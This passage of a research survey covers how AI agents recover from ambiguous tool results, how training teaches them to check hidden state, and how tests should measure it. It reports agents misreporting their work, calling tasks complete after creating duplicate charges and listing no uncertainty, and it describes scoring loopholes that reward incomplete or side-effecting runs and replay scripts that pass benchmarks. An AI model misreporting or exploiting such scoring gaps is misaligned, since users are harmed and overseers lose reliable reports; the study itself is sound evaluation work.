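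Li then estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates each factor accounts for:

| Factor | A lookup can settle it | A lookup can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool's contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of failure | 18% | 10% |

In a separate comparison of four harnesses, the harness accounted for 3% and 0%. The split between the two kinds of failure is exploratory, because Li added it after seeing how the planned analysis combined them. The model's 8% may also understate the importance of judgement, because that column includes double delivery, where all the models did equally badly. On late requests alone, GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. Agents that never repeated a late request avoided a duplicate in 99% of cases, and some asked a human operator instead.

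Li proves that waiting and checking the result can't always work. Suppose an agent follows a rule that always completes the task within an hour if the first request has failed for good. The agent must repeat the request at some point in that hour. If the first request is instead only slow and will take effect after two hours, the agent sees the same things in the first hour, so it still repeats the request and creates a duplicate. The agent can avoid this problem only if it knows the maximum time a request can remain in progress.

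In experiments, waiting before checking the result worked better when the delay was fixed. When requests always took effect after 90 seconds and software made agents wait two minutes before checking, 99% of runs produced exactly one effect. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every write accepted an idempotency key and software attached it, 94% of runs produced exactly one effect, and the average run took a minute and a half.

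Agents also misjudged how long to wait. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request created a duplicate. Nearly all had waited out the lookup's documented delay, but they counted it from the error instead of from the unknown time when the request would take effect. Where a service offered no lookup, the strongest models mostly asked the operator and duplicated 13% of writes, compared with about 30% where it offered an unreliable one.

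When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate.

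### Partly completed workflows

A timeout often comes in the middle of a longer job. Suppose the agent has created the team's calendar when the payment times out. It still has to import everyone's working hours and email the team that the scheduler is ready. Restarting the job could create a second calendar. Stopping would leave the import undone, even though the import doesn't depend on the payment. The email does depend on the payment, and the agent can't recall it if the payment turns out to have failed.

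Zhu, Chen and colleagues built a system for such cases (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). It records which steps remain, which depend on others and what each service guarantees. It also lists every hidden state that fits the evidence, and rules out any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate, in even one of those states, however unlikely. This is stricter than the cost calculation above, which allowed a 1.4% chance of charging Dana twice.

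A planner chooses from the remaining actions whether to look something up, continue with another step, wait, retry, undo something or hand the task to a person. The system declares the task complete only if the goal is met in every state that is still possible and will stay met after any pending requests take effect.

Undoing a step takes a compensating action, such as refunding a charge or deleting a calendar. Compensation doesn't erase what happened. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged twice before the refund. A compensating action can also time out, which leaves the agent with two unknown outcomes. Zhu and colleagues' system therefore checks compensating actions like any others. It also won't undo a step while another step that depends on it is in place or in progress. Under that rule, the agent couldn't delete the calendar while invitations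 to it were still going out.

Waiting for certainty can also use up time needed for other steps. In one scenario, the system had to remove an old configuration and then activate its replacement. An early version of the planner kept waiting before the removal and missed the deadline. The revised planner safely completed 28 of 37 test cases, the same number as three simpler policies. Its simulated fees were slightly lower than those of a set of fixed rules (188 units against 192), but it took about 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

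In a second experiment, two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, chose the actions, and the safety check blocked any that could do harm. They safely completed 9 of 58 cases with the evidence alone. When they also received the planner's recommended next step, they completed 30, and the number of blocked proposals fell from 317 to 123. All the extra completions came from eight of the 19 scenario types.

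Advice from the fixed rules might have been equally good, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that. Their system also received a full list of the ways each service might respond, including to future attempts. No vendor gives an agent that much information, so the results show what good advice can do when somebody already understands the services well.

### Who should carry the burden

The argument for relying on the agent's judgement is partly practical, because many services offer no idempotency keys and an agent has to work with them anyway. The strongest models already handle a lost confirmation well. Keys also depend on the client's judgement. Two identical requests don't show whether the second is an accidental repeat or another intended purchase, so the client has to make that clear by reusing a key or creating a new one.

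The argument for relying on the service starts from Li's proof that no amount of care can guarantee a task gets done exactly once if the request has no key and no known time limit. A service that accepts keys protects everyone who uses them correctly, including weak models.

The harness can help by storing the key and reusing it for every attempt, so the model can't alter it or pick the wrong one. But automatic retries in the harness can do harm. When Li added the kind many programs use by default, runs with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model knew anything had gone wrong. AWS documentation recommends running steps such as card charges at most once, with retries disabled. Overstating a safeguard's protection is also risky. In one of Li's tests, the model was told that a safeguard would check before any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then asked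 the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Shopify, which hosts online shops, requires agents to send an idempotency key when they complete or cancel a checkout, but Agentic Commerce, a protocol for purchases by agents, lists the key as optional. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as idempotent, but the mark is only a hint and doesn't make the call safe to repeat.

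The service should be mainly responsible for preventing duplicates, because it receives both requests and can refuse to act on the second. The agent still has to reuse the original key, avoid repeating an unprotected payment and admit when it doesn't know the outcome. Agents are currently poor at admitting this. In 90% of the runs in Li's main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A manager who read such a report would have no reason to check Dana's card for a second charge.

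## Training agents to check before they act

An agent that reports a payment as finished when it's unclear whether the payment went through may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers mostly train agents in two ways, and both can fail to teach them to check before they act. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

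### Why ordinary training neglects checks

Suppose developers record office staff setting up scheduling tools. One person configured the workspace herself and knows that the trial ends without renewing, so she clicks "Start free trial" at once. Another knows that his company's trial renews, so he closes the page. Neither opens the billing settings, because both already know what they would find there. If 70% of the recordings are like the first, a model that sees only the page learns to click 70% of the time and close it otherwise. It copies the decisions without the knowledge behind them. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show how to get that knowledge.

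Training agents on demonstrations that include checks may help only a little. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, used a program to produce near-ideal play in games where an agent must gather evidence before it answers. Training models to imitate the winning games raised accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points across nine model-benchmark combinations, but lowered it in two of them.

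Reinforcement learning depends on what the score covers. A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether two benchmarks' scoring programs check both. He edited correct runs by hand to omit or alter some of the work, or to add an unrequested change. In AppWorld, the programs rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but passed six runs in which a repeated final step had created an extra record. Three asked a colleague twice for the same share of a dinner bill, and three added the same song twice to a queue. Three published training methods use the dinner tasks and would give full marks to a run with the duplicate request.

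WorkArena has agents fill in ServiceNow forms through a real browser. A script in the page sets a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page and erases the flag. When the scoring program ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 usable runs with an extra field filled in. Both scoring gaps were simple to fix. Counting the new records caught all six AppWorld duplicates without failing a correct run, and storing WorkArena's flag outside the page closed the other gap. Abrich designed the edits after reading the scoring code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make these errors. A score that ignores duplicates doesn't encourage agents to create them, but it removes any reason to look for them, and if steps are penalized, looking lowers the score.

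Even an accurate score rewards a check only indirectly. Opening the billing settings doesn't itself affect the score. An attempt that includes this check outscores one without it only if the agent reads the renewal date, remembers it and later decides differently because of it.

Some training methods also get no signal from many of their attempts. GRPO, a common one, runs the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) points out that a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed provides no training signal. If every attempt gets the trial running, training doesn't favor the careful ones.

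### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, explain how an agent can get stuck without learning to check. They split its behaviour into action selection, which is choosing what to ask or look at, and belief tracking, which is updating the belief after the answer. With *s*\* as the hidden state and "~" meaning "drawn from", one turn runs

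*a*ₜ ~ π_AS(· | *b*ₜ), *o*ₜ ~ *O*(· | *s*\*, *a*ₜ), *b*ₜ₊₁ ~ π_BT(· | *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

Choosing questions and tracking beliefs each depend on the other to improve. If the agent uses answers poorly, a good question leads to no better result than a bad one, so the reward can't favour good questions. And if it asks poor questions, it gets few useful answers to learn from. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that when both skills are weak, one training update can improve question choice only in proportion to the agent's current skill at belief tracking, and can improve belief tracking only in proportion to the current levels of both skills. If both start near zero, the agent needs many updates to escape this state.

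To test the first half of this, they kept an agent's questions fixed and had a stronger reader interpret the answers. Asking informative questions then correlated much more strongly with higher reward than when the agent interpreted the answers itself. The agent's questions had been useful, but its poor interpretation of the answers had hidden this.

Another test used MediQ, in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. The researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". The table shows the model's accuracy as a percentage.

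| | Real answers | Every answer "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 55.5 |

Training raised accuracy by about 20 points when the patient answered and by 25 when the patient revealed nothing. The model had mostly become better at guessing from the opening description, and it also changed its first judgement less often. An agent trained this way on trial pages might learn which kinds of vendor usually renew and stop opening the billing settings. Its average results would improve even though it no longer checked the workspace it was in.

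Their remedy, AReW, moves credit between the steps of an episode. It labels a question +1 if it brought new information, −1 if it did not, and 0 if that is unclear. It can also label each belief update by whether the model's stated confidence in the correct answer rose. Reinforcement learning already gives each step an advantage *A*ₜ, an estimate of how much better than usual that step was. AReW replaces it with

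*A*ₜ + λ*u*ₜ,

where *u*ₜ is 1/*P* for each of the *P* steps labelled +1, −1/*N* for each of the *N* steps labelled −1, and 0 for the rest. In an episode with two useful questions and four useless ones, the useful ones gain λ/2 each and the useless ones lose λ/4 each. These changes add up to zero, and the reward for the final result stays as it was. If an episode has only one kind of label, AReW leaves it alone.

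The table compares training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, alone and with both sets of labels added. It gives scores out of 100 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, with AReW | Llama, PPO | Llama, with AReW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
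| Preferences, all six attributes | 32.0 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, all eight attributes | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Medical diagnosis | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

The other two of the nine tasks are versions of a telecom support benchmark with tools. In one, a simulated customer can also carry out repairs. Ordinary training led the agent to use its own tools less and have the customer do more. AReW raised the average reward on this task from 0.20 to 0.50. In the other, the agent works alone, and AReW raised its reward and sharply reduced failed tool calls. All nine tasks use questions, dialogue or tool calls, so none tests an agent that reads screens.

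The sizes of these gains are uncertain. In theory, AReW needs labels that are right more often than wrong. But with half the labels flipped at random, which makes them uninformative, Qwen still scored 30.3 on the three-attribute task, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. It also did better with 20% of labels flipped (65.0) than with 10% (40.0). Differences of ten or twenty points may therefore be partly due to chance in the training run, although a rise from 18 to 80 is harder to explain by chance.

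### VHD-Play: solve the problem first, then hide the numbers

AReW changes how training gives out credit. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, change the tasks, so that an agent has to find things out to do well and the best possible result is known. Their method, VHD-Play, works in five steps:

1. A program picks a type of mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order, and fills in random numbers.
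2. Ordinary solving software calculates the best achievable value, *u*\*, and the value of a simple default plan, *u*₀.
3. A language model turns the problem into a realistic scenario with at least ten tools. Some tools reveal hidden numbers, and others make commitments.
4. Automatic tests confirm that the scenario runs and, for most problem types, that the calculated best plan really earns *u*\*.
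5. The agent works through the tools and earns a total value *u*. Its score is (*u* − *u*₀)/(*u*\* − *u*₀), with anything below 0 counted as 0.

In one scenario, the agent manages three products in a hardware warehouse for six days. It can see demand forecasts, which may be misleading, and can look up the true demand for one product at a time. In optimisation problems like this one, the default plan trusts the forecasts and never looks anything up, so an agent that plans sensibly but doesn't check the figures scores roughly 0. Here the default plan earns 22.74 and scores 0, while the best plan earns 45.01 and scores 1, so a profit of 34 scores about 0.5.

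Shen and colleagues produced 3,300 environments for one to three cents each. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 of them, covering stock control, delivery routes and negotiation. Its average score on five families of problems rose from 0.204 to 0.815. It had trained on two of these families, but with different numbers. On the other three, its average rose from 0.14 to 0.77.

They also presented the same five families in other ways, which helps show what the model had learned.

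| Presentation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem written out | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Step by step through tools, all numbers given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Step by step through tools, numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The untrained model did badly when it worked through tools, even with every number visible, and hiding the numbers lowered its score by only another 0.027. Most of the improvement therefore came from following a plan as the situation changed, and less of the headline gain came from checking than it first seems.

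Gains were smaller in the families where looking is expensive or limited, which are a closer test. Scores rose by 0.16 on average where the agent could make only a limited number of look-ups, and only from 0.310 to 0.376 where it paid to inspect options one by one before choosing one.

In one task where inspections cost money, both versions of the model found the best option early, worth 93.29. The untrained model still inspected all fourteen candidates, which cost 134 and left it with a loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, having spent 27, and kept 66.29. Its reasoning was that another inspection would be worth the cost only if it found a far better option, which seemed unlikely. In a budgeting task, the untrained model checked too little. It looked up four of eight items before committing money and scored 0, whereas the trained model looked up all eight and scored 1. These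 are selected examples, but they suggest that the training taught the model to adjust how much it checks to the task.

Some of the skill carried over to tasks from other sources. A travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794, and the average over ten groups of tool-use tests rose from 61.25 to 64.08. The mean final balance over five runs of a simulated year of running an online business rose from 54,294 to 182,844. For comparison, the researchers gave the same starting model the same amount of training on EnvScaler, whose makers generate each environment before its scoring rules. That raised the travel-planning score to 0.753 but left the business balance almost unchanged and lowered the tool-use average to 58.56. The VHD-Play results come from one training run, and every environment was tool-based, with no screens to read.

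### Learning to act on doubt

Sin and colleagues reward an agent for continuing to look while the evidence still allows several answers. In one of their games, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. A guess would be right half the time, and a reward for the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a justified answer.

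The simulator knows how it hid the object and what each action would reveal. It can therefore calculate the exact belief *b* that the evidence supports at every step. The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), scores an action *u* by

log π\*(*u* | *b*),

where π\* is a teacher program that looks ahead using the exact belief, and π\*(*u* | *b*) is the probability that the teacher would take that action. Lifting either remaining cup scores about 0. Naming cup 4 scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. Training samples several possible next steps from the same point and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

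The researchers trained three small vision-language models on seven kinds of game, then tested them on new games of the same kinds (HiddenGames), on visual puzzles seen through a small moving window (Pro-Worlds), and in simulated kitchens (RoboQuest). The table gives percentages averaged or pooled over the three models.

| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
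| Accuracy, GRPO with reward for the final answer | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Accuracy, RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| Answered with enough evidence, untrained | 8 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Answered with enough evidence, RLVB | 51 | 12 | 74 |

Training made agents less likely to answer while they were still uncertain. Before each action, an agent listed the answers it still thought possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and this list had several entries, untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, while trained models did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. The trained agents didn't choose more revealing actions, and their answers were no more accurate given the same amount of evidence.

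Rewarding the written belief alone didn't work. One model trained that way scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, compared with 24.5% when the belief line was unrewarded, and its RoboQuest score fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. An agent can apparently learn to describe its uncertainty without acting on it. On the trial page, such an agent would write "the plan may renew" and click anyway.

Training made the two Qwen3-VL models more cautious, but they also ended about 9% of episodes without an answer, up from about 1%. The method needs a simulator that can list every possibility, and in the games used for training, observations were never wrong. Nobody could calculate beliefs this way for a real vendor's website, but the developers of a training copy could, because they choose its hidden settings.

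### Passing credit back to the check

Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, propose to credit a check with the value of the information it supplied. They would start from recorded episodes and train a model to estimate how good each action is. They would then delete one observation from the record, see which action looks best without it, and compare the results. In their notation, the value of observations *T* for the decision at step *t* is

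Λₜ(*T*; *A* | *B*) = *U*ₜ(*A* ∪ *T* | *B*) − *U*ₜ(*A* | *B*),

where *U*ₜ(*A* | *B*) is the value, judged with information *B*, of a decision made knowing only *A*.

In the earlier example with a 10% chance of renewal and a loss of 120, seeing the billing page lowers the expected cost from 8 to 0.8. The click that opened the page gets credit for this reduction of 7.2, even if the agent made it fifty steps earlier. If a later page repeats the renewal date, the earlier page gets the credit for that information.

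Strauss and colleagues prove that the true value of the check is at least this credit plus what the agent could earn while ignoring the observation at that later decision. Training could therefore use the sum as a minimum estimate. The proof assumes exact values, and errors in learned values could make the credit too high. The researchers haven't yet built the credit method. Their only experiment pilots a related memory system in a small grid world, trained with ordinary PPO, so it doesn't show whether the credit would help.

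Another approach requires less computation and needs no estimate of value. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalize the agent by a fixed amount whenever a step returns exactly the same observation as an earlier step in the episode. They report higher success and fewer invalid or repeated actions in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation.

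This rule would rightly discourage reloading the trial page. It would also penalise some necessary checks, such as checking the order history again a while after a payment timed out, if the list is still empty. And since the rule doesn't penalise opening new pages, an agent could avoid the penalty by opening irrelevant settings. A measure based on the later decision would handle both cases better, if it can be estimated reliably.

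### When reward teaches the hidden state

An agent may also fail to learn hidden state that it could work out entirely from what it has already seen. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied this with finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol and chooses about half of them; the rest are random. It never sees the state, and it earns a reward only if the machine ends in certain states. Because Allchin knew how the machine worked, he or she could compare the agent's reward with the best achievable and test whether a simple classifier could read the state from the internal activity of the agent's network.

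One such machine works like a switch that toggles renewal with each click. To know its position, the agent has to keep track of every click. A button labelled "Turn renewal off" is easier to track, because renewal is off after a click regardless of what happened before. Machines like the switch, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same state, are called permutation automata.

Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated machines. The agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 other machines. The networks could represent the state when Allchin taught it to them directly, so the failures came from training with reward. Most of the agents that failed also got low reward, and only 2 of the 106 got at least 85% of the best possible reward. But low reward didn't show that an agent had failed to learn the state, because some agents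 had learned it and still acted badly.

The training method had a large effect. On a counter with three states, PPO reached 96% of the best achievable reward, while A2C, an older and weaker method, reached 51%, close to the 48% from random play. Changing the task also helped. On a counter with five states, adding an action that left the state unchanged raised the reward from 50% to 89% of the best achievable. Showing the state on one step in ten raised it to 90%, or to 93% when the network also had to predict that signal. Supplying the state in training also produced the improvement in StateAliasBench, where Liu and colleagues trained a model on labelled histories.

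These tasks are small and synthetic, and business software may usually be easier for agents. Allchin derived seven automata from records of real processes, such as loan applications and building permits. All seven were of the easier kind, and agents learned every one.

### A training environment for the trial page

These training results come from dialogues, tool worlds, games, simulated kitchens and abstract machines, not from real software interfaces. Abrich's WorkArena audit used real browser pages, but it tested the scoring and trained no agent. The design below applies the same ideas to screens, and nobody has yet shown that it works there.

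The developers build a copy of the scheduling tool with test payments and simulated colleagues. Before each attempt, a program independently sets whether the trial renews, whether new calendars are visible to the whole organisation, and whether the vendor places a hold of 150 on the card. This gives eight kinds of workspace, all with the same trial page. The developers should confirm that the agent's inputs on that page match exactly across all eight. If workspaces with renewing trials loaded more slowly, the agent could learn to rely on loading time instead of opening the billing settings.

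The agent can pay for checks:

| Check | Price | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Open the billing settings | 0.5 | Whether the trial renews |
| Read the access settings | 0.5 | Who can see new calendars |
| Read the vendor's payment terms | 0.5 | The size of any hold |
| Ask the cardholder | 2 | Whether a hold would cause trouble |
| Reload the trial page | 0.1 | Nothing |

When the agent stops, the environment moves its clock past the end of the trial so that any renewal charge appears. It then compares every backend record with its starting value. A working scheduler adds to the score, but an on-screen "Trial started" message does not. Points are deducted for unwanted charges, unapproved access, harmful holds, duplicate records and the checks the agent made.

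How often each effect occurs determines what the agent learns. The next table covers renewal alone, with the same costs as before: 120 for an unwanted plan, 8 for declining and 0.5 for opening the billing settings.

| Workspaces where the trial renews | Click at once | Check first | Decline at once | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 8 | Click without looking |
| All | 120 | 8.5 | 8 | Decline without looking |
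| One in ten | 12 | 1.3 | 8 | Check, then decide |
| Half | 60 | 4.5 | 8 | Check, then decide |

In the first two rows, the agent makes the right decision every time in training, so a check only costs money. But in real workspaces where one trial in ten renews, the agent that learned to click would lose an average of 12 per page and the agent that learned to decline would lose 8, compared with 1.3 for the agent that checks.

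Training only on a mixture with these costs would teach the agent to check every time. Some trial pages should therefore state their terms openly, so that the agent learns to skip a check when it already has the answer. Some unwanted plans should cost only 6, so that clicking at once is best even if the trial might renew.

The training method can still undo this work. Suppose GRPO compares several attempts in the same workspace, with the hidden facts fixed. If the trial lapses, an attempt that clicks at once scores 0 and one that checks first scores −0.5. If it renews, the scores are −120 and −8.5. When one workspace in ten renews, checking scores much higher on average. But many versions of GRPO divide each group's score differences by their standard deviation, which gives the gap of 0.5 as much weight as the gap of 111.5. Nine groups in ten then train the agent to click without checking,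 and the one group that trains it to check has no more weight than each of the others.

Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division, as Shen and colleagues did in VHD-Play. Or they can score a click by its expected cost given the evidence, an approach similar to RLVB's. A blind click would then cost 12 in every workspace, whatever its outcome. They should also avoid VHD-Play's floor of zero on scores, because a mildly bad result and a charge of 2,880 would get the same score.

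### Penalties for side effects

The developers of this environment have to list the harms they want to penalise, and they may forget some. Researchers have looked for a general penalty that needs no such list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a state *y* is from a state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[γ^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty compares the present state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. It charges the agent for states that have become harder to reach.

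If the agent makes the calendar public and can switch it back in two steps, the reachability of the private setting falls by only 0.19. If an outsider has read the calendar, the agent can no longer reach any state in which no outsider has read it, so the penalty is larger.

Other methods learn reversibility from experience. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes one that trains a second policy to return the environment to its starting state. When the second policy is predicted to do badly, the main agent has probably done something hard to reverse. The paper also proposes learning a quantity that tends to rise on less reversible steps and subtracting this rise from the reward.

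All these penalties can discourage actions that the user wants. Starting the scheduling tool uses up the workspace's only free trial, so the agent can never return to a state where the trial is unused. A penalty on lost options applies even though the manager asked for that change. If the penalty is larger than the reward for a working scheduler, the best policy is to do nothing. If it is much smaller, the agent may cause serious harm to get the reward. Calculating the penalty also requires knowledge of the hidden state, which is available in a training environment but usually not to an agent in a live workspace.

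Li and Shi keep the reward for finishing the task but also score individual actions. A program checks each step against fixed rules, such as "read before you change anything" or "do not repeat a request that was just refused". It immediately penalises an action that breaks a rule and gives a small credit for one that meets a requirement. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode, while agents trained with the added penalties and credits almost never did.

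Another experiment used TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into isolated computers. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agents had not simply become passive. Task success was low either way, at 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference within the variation between runs. The result is good evidence that penalties can reduce harm, but there were too few successes to tell much about whether penalties make agents complete fewer tasks.

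When Li and Shi removed the reward for the outcome and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. They also advise against penalising a lack of progress, since an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.

An agent in the trial environment could fall into a milder form of this trap even with the outcome reward. If half the trials renew, the average penalty is 60 for clicking blindly, 8 for declining and 4.5 for checking first. An agent that rarely opens the billing settings early in training will soon learn that declining is better than clicking blindly. It may settle on declining before it has checked often enough to learn that checking first is better.

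Li and Shi's full method starts with a few scripted demonstrations of rule-following behaviour, and phases out the penalties and credits once the agent complies reliably. Without the demonstrations and credits, penalties did not consistently produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. For the trial page, a demonstration could open the billing and access settings, make the calendar private and then start the trial. The rule could forbid starting a trial before reading both pages. A program can confirm from the log that the agent opened the pages, but not that it understood them, so an agent could satisfy the rule and still start a trial that renews. The score on the final backend records would reveal that mistake.

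## Testing whether an agent checks when it should

A test that scores only completion can rank a careless agent above a careful one. Suppose one agent starts the trial without looking further, and another reads the billing settings first. If the trial will lapse, both agents leave a working scheduler and get the same score. If it will renew, the careful agent stops to report the problem and scores lower than the careless one, which still leaves a working scheduler.

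### How a script that never looked at the screen passed

Many benchmarks also start each task from the same state, which rewards an agent for knowing the right sequence of clicks. To measure this effect, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful runs by frontier models, then wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The table gives success rates in percent.

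| Benchmark | Recorded model | Model | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The script can beat the model because it needs only one recorded success per task. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83%. If the software always responds the same way, the script can repeat that success indefinitely.

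Developers often report this chance as pass@k. D'Oro and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents that operate software, because every attempt changes the system. For example, an agent that sets up the scheduler correctly on its fifth attempt may have emailed the whole company during the first four.

The paper's own benchmark, DigiWorld, varies the stored data, visual theme and opening screen of 15 Android apps, and scores agents by querying the apps' databases. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out. These variations test whether an agent reads the screen, but developers also have to vary facts that the screen doesn't show to test whether the agent checks anything else.

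### Matched workspaces

The copy of the scheduling tool proposed for training could also serve as a test if the developers keep the test workspaces out of training. They would build the workspaces in pairs that share the same request and history, but the trial would renew in only one of the two. Each pair would come in three versions. In the first two versions, the trial pages in both workspaces would have to match exactly, as in StateAliasBench's pairs.

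| Where the terms appear | If the trial lapses | If the trial renews |
|---|---|---|
| In the billing settings | Check, then start | Check, then stop and report |
| Nowhere the agent can look | Ask or decline | Ask or decline |
| On the trial page | Start without checking | Stop and report without checking |

When the terms appear nowhere, the agent has the same evidence in both workspaces, so it should behave the same in both. This version tests whether the agent admits that it can't find out. The version with the terms on the trial page tests whether the agent checks needlessly. A simulated colleague should be available to answer questions, since otherwise an agent that asks can't finish the task.

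After each trial ends, a program scores it from the backend records, as in training. Here the program compares those records with the changes the user authorised, which also catches any damage caused by the agent's checks. It scores the accuracy of the agent's final report separately.

### Four abilities to test separately

When an agent makes a harmful click, it may not have noticed that evidence was missing, or it may have chosen a useless check, misread the result or failed to change its decision. The click alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but testers can tell them apart by giving the agent progressively more help.

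| Ability | What the agent receives | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing missing evidence | The request and the trial page | Whether it looks further or asks before clicking |
| Choosing a check | A note that the renewal terms are unknown | Whether it opens the billing settings or, say, reloads the page |
| Reading the result | The billing page | Whether it gives the correct renewal date and price |
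| Changing the decision | A sentence stating that the trial renews, and the price | Whether it stops |

An agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, completes the whole sequence only 66% of the time. Each kind of help should be tested in separate runs, because an agent given a note about unknown terms can't be tested on whether it would have noticed them itself. A "check terms" button could make an agent such as Claude Sonnet 5 seem more likely to check than it is, since in Chu and Huang's scenarios it sought information mainly when doing so was labelled as an audit.

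### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, each with a trial page. On 100 of the pages, the terms correctly state that the trial lapses. The other 100 give no terms, and 40 of those trials renew. The billing settings always show correctly whether a trial renews. As before, an unwanted plan costs 120, declining costs 8, and a check costs 0.5.

| Agent | Trials started | Harmful | Harmless | Checks | Total cost |
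|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0 | 4,800 |
| Always checks | 160 | 0 | 160 | 200 | 420 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Checks when the page gives no terms | 160 | 0 | 160 | 100 | 370 |
| Same, but skips ten of those checks, four of them on trials that renew | 164 | 4 | 160 | 90 | 813 |

Scoring agents by the share of trials they start gives 100% to the agent that never checks and 80% to the careful agents. If the score counts only harm, the agent that always refuses ties for the best score. Testers therefore need to report harm, harmless completions and the extra work that checking takes together.

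They should also report harm as a share of the tasks where harm was possible. The agent in the last row caused harm in 2% of all tasks but in 10% of the 40 dangerous ones. Adding more harmless tasks would lower the 2% figure without making the agent any safer.

Perfect selective checking saves only 50 compared with always checking, and a single missed renewal adds about 112. When a check costs this little, an agent that always checks is the better choice unless the selective one is nearly perfect. If each check means asking a colleague, at a cost of 2, always checking costs 720 and perfect selective checking costs 520. The selective agent's total is then still lower if it misses one renewal, but not if it misses two.

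### How much a clean record proves

An agent that does no harm in the 40 dangerous workspaces may still be fairly dangerous. If its true rate of harm were 7.2%, it would have a 5% chance of doing no harm in all 40, since 0.928^40 ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 7%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so 300 independent runs without harm rule out only rates above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs.

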